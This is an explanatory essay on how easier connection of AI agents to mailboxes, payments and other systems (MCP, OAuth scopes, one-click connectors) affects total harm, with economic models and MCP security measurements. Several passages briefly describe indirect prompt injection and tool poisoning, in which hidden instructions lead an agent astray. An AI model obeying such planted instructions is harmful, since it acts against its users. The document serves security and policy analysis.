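# Integration friction and the safety of deployed AI agents

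## What is integration friction?

Integration friction is the work, delay and permission involved in connecting an AI agent to live systems it could act on, such as mailboxes, databases and payment accounts. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read from outside systems and act on them with little step-by-step direction. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines agents as language models combined with ordinary software that can call external tools. For example, a model without tools can draft a refund email for somebody to copy and send, while a model with a mail tool can send the email itself. How quickly a firm can add that tool depends on integration friction, which includes who has to write code, who has to agree, and how long they take.

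Software companies have greatly reduced this friction since late 2024, mostly because it was a nuisance. But some of it had also made someone consider what the agent should be able to access.

### The parts of a connection

A tool is a single function that an agent can call, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or sending a message. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it takes. The model picks a tool based on its description and fills in the inputs, and the program around the model makes the call and passes back the result. A connector is a ready-made link that gives an agent access to one service, usually with a whole set of tools.

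Most tools are built on an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The service has to check whose data a program may access. The simplest way is with an API key, a long string of characters that serves as proof of permission. Anyone who has the key has that access, so security engineers treat API keys as secrets, like passwords and tokens.

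The main alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each unit of access is called a scope, and scoping means choosing which data and actions a connection covers. For Gmail, Google offers one scope for only sending mail, another for only viewing messages and settings, and a much broader one that lets a program send mail and read or permanently delete everything in the mailbox. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs.

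### One protocol in place of many integrations

Companies used to write separate software to connect an agent to each service. Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a trade-press explainer, calls this software "glue code". In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to services that is now hosted by the Linux Foundation. An MCP server offers one service's tools in a form that any compatible agent can use. The agent's application runs an MCP client, which requests the list of tools from the server and gives it to the model.

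A shared protocol reduces the number of integrations that developers have to write. If 10 agent products each need their own integration with 50 services, developers have to write 10 × 50 = 500 pieces of software. Under a shared protocol, each product needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. The gap widens as the market grows. Adding a fifty-first service requires ten more integrations without the protocol, but only one more server with it. Sixty is an approximation, because real products still differ in ways that the standard does not eliminate. For example, Google runs a second, reduced version of its Gmail server for agent applications that cannot display its approval prompts.

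The protocol removes the need to write separate software for each of the 500 possible links between a product and a service, but somebody still has to permit each link. Permission now makes up much of the remaining work. When the protocol's maintainers published a new version in July 2026, they reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, though they gave no figure and based this on their impression from a year of discussions (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

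Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that covers permission, sets out OAuth consent for a remote server roughly as follows.

1. The client sends the server a request with no token attached. The server refuses it, points the client to an authorization server (the system that issues tokens) and, ideally, names the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server.
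3. The client opens a browser page, where the person who owns the account signs in and authorizes the access.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back with a code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks that the token is meant for it.

A person takes part only in the third step, and the scopes in the request determine what that person has to consider. If the server has named no scopes, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to hold only the minimum for basic use, but the server's developer writes it. Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine typically takes its credentials, often a stored API key, from the settings there, and then a consent page doesn't have to appear.

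### Connecting a work mailbox, three ways

Suppose that a firm keeps its mail in Gmail and an employee wants an agent to read incoming messages and answer the routine ones.

The slowest route is a custom integration. A developer creates a project in Google's cloud console, switches on the Gmail API, fills in the consent page and declares the scopes. The console issues a client ID and a client secret, which identify the new program to Google. The developer then writes code to run the sign-in, store the tokens safely, search and fetch mail, and send replies. Finally, the developer wraps each function as a tool for the model.

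If an outside company wants to sell the program, Google has to review it next. Reading mail requires what Google calls restricted scopes. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the developer to explain why narrower scopes would not be enough and to film a demonstration of how the program uses the access. If the data passes through the developer's servers, an independent assessor has to test the system's security every year. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives six weeks as the expected time for this kind of review and limits a program that has not passed it to 100 users over the project's lifetime. A firm that builds the program for its own staff can mark it as internal and skip the review, though its administrator may still have to approve it.

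Google designed the question about narrower scopes, and the assessor's test, to make somebody think about risk. Writing the code had a similar effect, though nobody planned it. A developer who had to write a function for sending mail had to decide whether the agent should send mail at all, and the agent had no tool for deleting messages unless somebody wrote one. None of this guaranteed careful thought, since a developer in a hurry could still ask for access to the whole mailbox and leave the client secret in the code.

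The second route is an MCP server, and Google runs one for Gmail. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists 30 ready-made tools, including ones for sending, replying to, forwarding and trashing mail. An earlier version of the guide listed nine, none of which sent anything. The employee, or somebody in the IT department, still has to create a project and a client ID, paste the server's address, the ID and the secret into the agent's settings, and sign in, but nobody writes code. The guide also supplies the scopes, so the person copies four lines instead of choosing the scopes themselves, as the custom developer had to.

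Google has since made this process even shorter with a "quick setup" that puts the project, the APIs and the client ID on a single page. It requires no review of the program and no separate consent page, provided the program works with only one person's account. An administrator can forbid staff to create projects, in which case the employee has to use an existing project or ask for permission. Otherwise, the reminders to think about risk come from Google. Its guide warns of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Its server also asks for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending mail, if the agent's application can display the request.

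The third route is the one-click connector, for which the agent's maker has already done the registration and coding. According to Anthropic's instructions, a Claude user selects Gmail from a directory of connectors, presses Connect, signs in to Google and grants the permissions on the page. The connector at first only searched and summarised mail, but Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that an update let it send, reply and forward as well. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that on company plans, an owner of the firm's account has to enable the connector before any employee can sign in. People at the firm therefore have two chances to consider the risk, when the owner enables the connector for the whole firm and when an employee glances at Google's consent page.

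The second of those moments can also be eliminated. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an Anthropic product announcement and so hardly a neutral source, describes a "zero-touch setup for the end user" in which an administrator authorizes a connector once and employees find it already connected when they first log in. Employees therefore make no decision when the connector is linked to their accounts.

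Some agents need no integration. An agent that operates a browser or a desktop clicks and types on the same pages as a person, so it can use whatever accounts are open there. Nobody has to register a program, choose scopes or store a key for it. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and one of them, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked through a remote browser. They found no permission settings for that browser, and the agent freely took actions, such as opening Gmail, that required permission in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode. Controls on connectors and scopes do not apply to agents that work this way.

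### Incidental and deliberate friction

The steps in the mailbox example exist for different reasons. Incidental friction is friction that nobody intended as a safeguard, such as learning how the Gmail API works, writing the send function, or copying a client secret from one screen to another. Deliberate friction is friction that somebody added as a safeguard, such as Google's review or the owner's switch on a company plan. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the step becoming instant and automatic. An engineer would welcome that change for the copying, but Google's review would lose its purpose if it approved every program in a second.

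Incidental friction can still protect people. When connecting an agent takes weeks of coding, a firm connects fewer agents, and colleagues have time to hear about the project and object. But the delay depends on how difficult the API is, not how dangerous the integration is, so a harmless integration can take longer than a dangerous one. The protection also disappears without anyone deciding to remove it, because a standard like MCP, which shortens the coding, is adopted as the ordinary engineering improvement it is. Anyone who wants the delay back has to add it deliberately.

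Microsoft, which sells agent software and has an interest in showing that it can be both quick and safe, describes doing this internally. Swetha Kumar, a security engineer there, calls the ease of connection under MCP "a win and a risk". Before staff can use an MCP server, its owner declares what the server does, which data it touches and how callers prove who they are, and reviewers check it for security and privacy. Staff can then move quickly. In Microsoft's example, a customer support team picked an approved connector for looking up case histories and had a first version running before lunch, without filing any tickets. Reviewers had considered the connector's risk earlier, without knowing what the support team would do with it.

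### Before the connection and during the work

Deliberate friction for agents takes three main forms, which act at different times. The first is default-deny, under which nothing may connect until someone with authority allows it. Examples are the owner's switch for Claude connectors and Microsoft's list of approved servers. The second is scoping, which happens as somebody makes the connection and may be done carefully by hand or hardly at all. An administrator who links Google Workspace to Claude with a stored key can list the exact scopes to request, but if they leave the field empty, the connector requests a broad default scope, according to Anthropic's setup instructions.

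Approval steps come later, while the agent runs. At each one, the agent waits until a person allows or refuses a particular action. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call but prescribes no design, so the practice varies by product. Claude's chatbot has three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval, and blocked. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which the user must approve most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. The default for interactive sessions is a different mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

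The timing of a decision affects what the person making it can know. Someone who chooses scopes has to guess in advance what the agent will need, and a generous guess stays in force until somebody revisits it. At an approval step, the user can see the actual email and its recipient, but may be reviewing the fortieth such request of the day with other work waiting. If an agent tries to do something outside its scopes in the middle of a task, MCP lets the client send the user back to the consent page to grant wider access. The user then chooses scopes under the conditions of an approval step.

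One question is how easier integration affects the number of agents people connect to live systems and how risky those connections are. Another is whether deliberately added friction reduces the harm agents do or sends people to less guarded routes, such as a private account, a key pasted into a settings file or an agent in a browser.

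## How could friction raise or lower total harm?

The expected harm from AI agents in a year is the number of deployments, times the chance of an incident in each, times the average severity of an incident, or H = N × p × s. Suppose 1,000 firms run one agent each, each agent has a 2% chance of causing an incident during the year, and the average incident costs the people affected $50,000. Then H = 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million.

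Friction can change any of these numbers. A long approval queue might reduce N because some firms give up, while a prompt that shows the recipient of an email might reduce p. Severity depends partly on how far a mistake spreads before anyone stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this spread (propagation) as a separate factor in expected harm. Its example is a purchasing agent that relies on a bad vendor page and places forty orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk who misread the same page would have placed one.

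### Who deploys when integration gets cheaper

A firm will usually deploy an agent if v > c + kh, where v is the benefit the firm expects, c is the cost of integration, h is the expected harm from that deployment, and k is the share of that harm that falls on the firm.

The marginal deployer is the firm whose expected benefit from deploying an agent is about equal to the integration cost plus the risk it bears, so a small change in cost determines whether it deploys. Suppose a custom integration costs $12,000 and a ready-made connector costs $500 in staff time. A firm that expects a benefit of $10,000 and bears $1,000 of risk would not pay for the custom integration, but it would use the connector.

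Newcomers like this may be less skilled than the firms that deployed earlier. A company that can write its own Gmail integration has at least one developer who has read about permission scopes, whereas anyone can connect a ready-made one. Newcomers may also have less at stake in each project, because projects with large payoffs were worth doing even when integration was harder. Suppose that 2,000 newcomers join the original 1,000 firms, with twice the chance of an incident (4%) but an average severity of only $10,000. They add 2,000 × 0.04 × $10,000 = $800,000 of expected harm. Total expected harm rises by 80%, but the average per deployment falls from $1,000 to $600, so someone who looked only at averages would think that agents had become safer.

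Small projects can still cause large accidents, because the harm depends on how much the agent can access rather than on how useful its task is. An employee who wants a weekly summary of one client's emails may connect the whole mailbox, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can then reach all of the mail. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

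Newcomers may be safer than the first firms because they use a maintained connector instead of homemade code. The connector's maker can store tokens properly and fix a flaw once for everybody. If the connector halves the newcomers' chance of an incident, they add $400,000 of expected harm instead of $800,000. Total expected harm still rises from $1 million to $1.4 million if the first 1,000 firms keep their homemade code, but it falls to $900,000 if they switch to the connector and their risk also halves. The total therefore depends heavily on whether connectors replace existing homemade integrations or only add new ones. A shared connector also adds a risk that homemade code lacks, because one flaw in it exposes every firm that uses it.

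### Harm that falls on other people

The deployment condition includes only k, the firm's own share of the harm. Economists call a cost to people outside a decision an externality, and pollution is the usual example. The IMF (2010) explains that a polluter considers its direct costs and profit but ignores the cost to the people its pollution harms, so the cost to society is larger than the private cost.

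The firm in the earlier example expects a $10,000 benefit and bears $1,000 of risk, so with the $500 connector it gains $8,500. But if the agent can also send clients' records to the wrong people, and this adds $12,000 of expected harm to the clients, the deployment loses $3,500 in total. At the old integration cost of $12,000, the firm would not have deployed the agent, so incidental friction would have prevented a bad deployment. The same friction would also have stopped a firm with the same expected benefit from deploying an agent that only looked up train times, and that deployment would have been worth having.

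Choi models this problem formally. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security, and a breach can hurt outsiders as well as the firm. Choi proves that the firm deploys at least as much as would be best for society. In the financial services example, outsiders lose as much as the firm does from a breach. The firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84 on the model's scale, while a regulator who could control deployment but not security spending would choose 0.26. In the retail example, where outsiders lose only 30% as much as the firm, the levels are much closer, at 2.62 and 2.26. Choi used IBM's data on breach costs to rank the industries, but these are worked examples, not estimates of actual AI deployment.

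Firms that escape the cost of accidents also have less reason to check what their agents do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms find it worthwhile to spend far less on checking when harms are diffuse and penalties are weak. A low k can therefore raise p as well as N.

Even careful firms can deploy agents too much. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Negligence gives people a reason to be careful, but not to do the risky thing less often. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, which draws on Shavell's work, gives the example of drivers who avoid speeding but still make trips whose expected harm to others exceeds their own benefit. A court would consider how fast they drove but not whether the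 trip was worth making. Similarly, a firm could choose narrow scopes and read every email before its agent sends it, yet run the agent for a saving too small to justify the remaining risk to customers.

Making firms pay for all the harm would push k towards one, but someone must first trace the harm to a firm. This is hard in the purchasing case from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* because the vendor's page, the software that retrieved it, the model, the authority to place orders and the slow review cycle all contributed.

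### When safer tools lead to more use

A safer connector reduces the expected harm from each deployment, but it may also encourage people to deploy more. Energy economists call the same problem the rebound effect. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kWh a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kWh, but if cheaper cooling leads people to use 1 kWh more, the rebound is 10% of the saving.

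For agents, if a connector halves the harm from each of the original 1,000 deployments, the expected saving is $500,000. If the number of similar deployments then rises to 1,200, total harm is $600,000 and the rebound is 20%. If the number doubles, the saving disappears. Any further growth makes total harm higher than at the start, which energy economists call backfire. The economist William Stanley Jevons suggested in 1865 that this could happen with industrial energy use.

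Gillingham and colleagues find little support for backfire in energy. In the more reliable studies of petrol and electricity in rich countries, the direct rebound is 5 to 40%, and in most of them it is 5 to 25%. Applying those figures to agents would be rash, because they come mostly from modest changes in running costs among people who already drive or use electricity, whereas a connector can cut set-up time from weeks to minutes and bring in people who had no agent.

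Connectors also change several things at once. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a pure gain in efficiency from an improvement that comes with other changes to the product. They describe a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7% after households replaced a refrigerator and rose after they replaced an air conditioner, perhaps because the new appliances were larger or quieter. Google's Gmail server similarly gained new tools as it became easier to set up.

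Choi's model can produce backfire too. Suppose a firm gets so much better at containing breaches that their severity falls from the model's healthcare level to its retail level. The firm then raises deployment from 1.00 to 2.62 and cuts its security spending per unit of deployment from 1.00 to about 0.19. Multiplying out Choi's formulas shows that the firm's expected breach loss rises from 2.00 to about 3.12, even though each breach does less damage for a given amount of deployment. Its profit net of that loss rises from 0.50 to 3.42. More harm can therefore accompany a large gain. As Gillingham and colleagues point out for energy, a rebound leaves society worse off only if the added external costs exceed the private benefits.

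The cut in security spending is an example of risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. The best-known case is the seat belt. *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong) discusses Peltzman's 1975 study of the first American car safety regulations, which found that accidents became more common but less harmful, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the idea of an offsetting response. He says that critics dispute the size of that response.

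Later studies suggest that seat belts make drivers only slightly less careful. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia), which used data up to 2019, associated the stricter kind of seat belt law with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

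Agent users might compensate more than drivers do. A seat belt gives a driver little reason to make extra trips, but a user who trusts an approval step can benefit at once by letting the agent handle payments as well as email. The seat belt studies make a complete offset look unlikely as a general rule, but they can't show how large the offset is for agents.

### Which users a hurdle keeps out

Deliberate friction can reduce harm by preventing some deployments, but its effect depends on which ones it prevents. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) studied a similar problem in welfare programmes in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, using the word "ordeal" for a burden that people have to accept to qualify for a benefit. Eyal and Herlitz list long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care. If one applicant would gain 100 units of welfare from a payment and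 another would gain only 10, an ordeal that reduces each applicant's welfare by 11 units will deter only the second, without anyone having to find out who needs the money more.

An ordeal of this kind sorts people by how much they stand to gain, which for an agent is v, but the person setting the hurdle cares mainly about h. A careless firm with a lucrative use will put up with the hurdle, while a careful charity with a modest use may give up. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that a restriction should be substantially harder on impostors than on the intended recipients. A hurdle for agents should likewise be harder on careless users than on careful ones.

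Suppose two firms, one careful and one careless, each expect to gain $3,000 from an agent. A wait that costs both firms the same amount stops both if it costs more than $3,000 and neither if it costs less. Now replace the wait with a requirement to list the data the agent will touch and to try the agent on test accounts first. This might cost the careless firm $4,000 but the careful firm only $500, because the careful firm would have done most of the work anyway. The careless firm then either drops out or becomes more careful by doing the work.

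Google's review of outside Gmail programs tests partly for care and partly for patience and money. A developer who has thought about scopes can easily explain why narrower ones would not be enough. The six-week wait is hardest on developers in a hurry, and the yearly security assessment on those with little money, though the assessor may also find real faults. Haste and lack of money sometimes go with carelessness, as in a start-up rushing to launch, but a small firm with little money can still be careful.

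Some hurdles favour careless users. Someone who ticks every box on a form without reading it finishes in thirty seconds, while a careful applicant may spend an afternoon checking the answers. Unless a reviewer also checks them, the form burdens the people it should let through more than it burdens careless applicants.

Even a well-designed ordeal wastes the time of everyone who completes it. Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* describes ordeals as burdens that bring no direct benefit to others. Careful scoping is better in this respect because the effort reduces the connection's access.

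The comparison with welfare is limited because someone who can't get a connector approved may still run the agent by an unsanctioned route, whereas someone who refuses to queue for a payment goes without it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that developers bypass the governed path where it is harder than the ungoverned one, and suggests making registration and credentials easy to get on the governed path.

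### When added friction reduces harm

A simple formula can combine these effects. Let total harm before the new friction be 1, and let b be the share from deployments the friction stops. Friction may also multiply the harm from the remaining deployments by a factor r, which is below 1 if people choose narrower scopes or catch mistakes, and above 1 if they feel protected and take more risks. Total harm after the friction is then (1 − b)r.

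Some of the stopped use will reappear elsewhere. Let d be the share that does, weighted by harm, so that a displaced payments agent counts for more than a displaced calendar agent. Let m be how many times riskier the new route is than the old one. The displaced use then causes harm of b × d × m, and total harm relative to before is

(1 − b)r + bdm.

If the friction has no effect on the remaining deployments, r = 1 and the expression becomes 1 − b + bdm, which is less than 1 only when dm is less than 1. For example, if the other route is three times as risky, friction helps only when less than a third of the stopped use moves there. The size of b affects how much total harm changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

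The table shows three cases in which the stopped deployments accounted for 40% of the harm (b = 0.4) and the other route is three times as risky (m = 3). All these inputs are illustrative.

| Change in remaining harm (r) | Share displaced (d) | Calculation | Harm relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 3 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 | 1.02 |

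When half the stopped use moves to the riskier route, total harm rises by 20%. When only a fifth moves, it falls by 16%. In the last case, the friction makes the remaining deployments 30% less harmful, but total harm still rises slightly. The friction would have to make those deployments a third less harmful to keep total harm from rising when half the stopped use moves.

Risk compensation can cancel much of the reduction in harm from friction. If only a fifth of the stopped use moves elsewhere but the remaining users become 20% more harmful (r = 1.2), total harm falls to 0.96 of its original level, compared with 0.84 without that increase.

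Counting deployments instead of harm can overestimate b. If a hurdle stops 60 out of 100 agents, but those 60 only summarised public web pages, they might account for 2% of the harm. Stopping a single agent with access to payments could prevent more. That agent would also count heavily towards d if its owner found another way to run it.

The formula leaves out the benefits people lose when friction stops a useful deployment, and the time everyone else spends getting through it. If nobody evaded a ban on all agents, the ban would get a perfect score of zero, even if the agents would have done far more good than harm.

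## Did cheaper integration bring more agents and riskier ones?

Between late 2024 and early 2026, the number of tools available to AI agents grew greatly, and people increasingly installed tools that let agents change things rather than only read them. This suggests a higher N and perhaps a higher s in the formula H = N × p × s. But researchers have mostly counted tools, downloads and flaws in code, which are only rough guides to how many agents are working and how much harm they do. Models also improved during this period, so some of the growth would probably have happened even if connecting an agent had not become easier.

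### What the new tools let agents do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the most detailed count of MCP servers. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub, where most developers publish their MCP servers, and Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers. The search found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects that nobody had starred (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

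Claude also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, for example by querying a database. Reasoning tools plan or calculate. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a calendar or a bank balance. People with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of the tools without seeing Claude's answers, and their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time.

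By Stein's count, agents had access to about 4,888 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, or 36 times as many. Stein could match 3,854 of the servers to monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main package libraries for JavaScript and Python. Those downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million over the same period. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% for servers published by registered companies. The growth in volume matters more here than the change in mix, because total downloads grew 175-fold, and downloads of action tools would have grown by the same factor even if their share had stayed at 27%.

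Much of the shift came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser, control a computer or run any code. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved some ability to act. An agent with a browser can act on any site where its user has signed in, whereas a Gmail tool can do damage only in Gmail. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers, so the change came from what people installed rather than from what developers wrote. Claude's labels are less reliable here, since human labellers agreed with them only 72% of the time.

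Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein rated the stakes of each tool by the occupation it supports, using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Ratings by occupation can exaggerate the danger, though, because tools for a high-stakes job often do its less risky parts. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

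AI agents also helped build many of these servers. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's records, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author, and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true shares are probably higher, because much AI help leaves no trace. This help presumably made servers quicker to write, adding to the effort MCP itself saved.

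### What a download leaves out

Stein warns against treating downloads as a measure of use, because a download only records an installation. An automated system that installs a browser server on every new virtual machine adds a download each time, while a server that an employee installs once and uses every day for a year counts once. Download records also don't show which tools an agent called, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two perception tools and eight action tools, 100 downloads count as 200 perception uses and 800 action uses, even if every agent only reads. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the npm total, so one popular browser tool or one wrong label could change the trend considerably.

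The data also leave out some of the easiest routes. Adding a ready-made connector to a chatbot, as in the one-click Gmail example, doesn't count as a download from npm or PyPI, and neither does connecting to a server that someone else hosts. People who can't code are likely to use these routes, so Stein's figures leave out many of the newcomers whom easier integration should bring in. Stein suggests that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

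Some of the growth may also come from firms replacing integrations they already had. A firm that swaps its homemade Gmail integration for an MCP server adds to Stein's count without deploying a new agent. The count starts close to zero because MCP was new, and it leaves out the custom integrations that existed before.

### How many servers are real, and how safe are they?

Lists of servers are an even worse guide to deployment. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 listings from six online marketplaces and judged only 49.1% of them valid. The rest included placeholders, copies of other projects and abandoned work. Even the valid group seems to contain some entries that don't belong. When the researchers collected their data in 2025, 21.9% of valid servers had been inactive for more than a year, so their developers must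 have last updated them in MCP's first weeks or before it existed.

Large totals are therefore weak evidence on their own. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 67,057 servers from six registries, several of which Guo and colleagues had also used. They found exploitable vulnerabilities in 833 servers but checked only part of the collection, so dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the rate.

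A later study, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), covers all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Anyone can publish a server there under a name that agent applications look up when they install it. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and scanned it for 31 patterns that often indicate a security flaw. The most common finding, in 9.57% of servers, was unauthenticated exposure, meaning code that opens a server to the network without properly checking who is calling. The scan produced at least one high-severity finding of any kind in 11.14% of servers.

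Pattern matching raises many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% of them to be real. That share varied by type of flaw and was 71% for unauthenticated exposure, which lowers the estimated rate of that flaw from 9.57% to about 6.8%. The corrected rate for all high-severity problems is roughly 7.6%. Kraishan did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws on a running server. The scan found no cases of tool poisoning, a much-discussed attack that hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, but it could have missed well-disguised ones. Kraishan attributes most of the risk to unsafe defaults in the templates and frameworks that developers use, rather than to attackers.

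A single snapshot can't show whether servers became riskier as they became easier to build. Kraishan found that older projects were more likely to have a high-severity finding, even after allowing for their size and popularity. This is weak evidence that newcomers were not much more careless, since older projects have had longer to fall out of date and newer ones may benefit from a stricter standard. MCP's first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and the maintainers introduced OAuth in March 2025.

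Kraishan also found that servers often change after people install them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that a description or destination changed while their registry identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were only rewritten descriptions. More seriously, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host, and MCP does not notify people who had already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry offers no way to tell a routine move from a takeover.

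The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it wouldn't show if a server gained the ability to send mail, as Google's Gmail server did. Someone who considered the risk carefully when connecting an agent may therefore have approved tools quite different from those the agent now uses.

### When easy hosting is safer

Servers running on the open internet look less secure than the code in the registry. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 7,973 live remote servers, and 40.55% of them let anyone use their tools without signing in. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one let anyone who could connect look up more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including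 names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use but had left out authentication.

A hosting company can prevent that mistake. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to reach 179 remote servers in June 2025 and got through to 76. Of the 56 on Smithery's hosting service, 53 (94.6%) required authentication and the other three failed during the connection, so none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication, seven were open and three failed. Smithery puts its own OAuth system in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to write a sign-in step themselves.

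| Study | Servers examined | Open without authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers found across the internet | 40.55% |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 servers in the official registry | 9.57%, or 6.83% after correction |
| Sohail | 56 reachable servers on Smithery | None |
| Sohail | 20 reachable servers hosted elsewhere | 35% |

These figures support the idea that newcomers can be safer than earlier developers if they use a well-maintained service. But the evidence comes from one platform at one time, and Sohail points out that developers who choose Smithery may be more careful anyway. Cloudflare's network also carried 65 of the 76 servers, so a serious failure there could affect most of them at once.

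Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, so requiring OAuth doesn't guarantee that it works properly. In 96.6% of the servers, they found flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets an agent's application register itself with a server without a developer doing it by hand. Automatic registration makes it practical for many different applications to connect, but it also gives attackers something new to exploit. The study covered only servers that supported automatic registration, so it can't show whether manual registration would have been safer overall.

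### Personal agents for the general public

None of these studies covers the personal agents that large companies launched in the second half of 2026. Meta launched one, Muse, in August. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Meta has an interest in publicising a large number, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people use the agent regularly or have connected a mailbox or payment card to it.

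OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. According to OpenAI's product announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

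OpenAI has continued to make connecting easier. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, which could let them reach services that have no connector. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, ChatGPT will also start suggesting apps during conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. They will be able to connect a suggested app on the spot, so they may decide what it can access while they are busy with something else.

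But integration cost doesn't seem to have delayed the wider release of Dots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the company started with a small group because Dots needed so much computing power and because it wanted to learn how people used them. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said that a mass release would require a breakthrough in efficiency, and OpenAI now says it has achieved one. Forlini reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as an earlier one on more challenging everyday tasks. Cheaper computing could therefore explain some of the growth in agents, along with cheaper integration and better models.

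### Separating cost from capability

In the deployment condition v > c + kh, cheaper integration reduces the cost c, while a better model increases the benefit v because the agent can do more of the work. Cheaper computing also increases v if v is net of running costs. Any of these changes would bring in new deployers, and a graph of downloads would look much the same whichever was responsible. Models clearly improved. Stein contrasts customer service agents on older models such as GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests, with research agents on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which can keep track of long projects.

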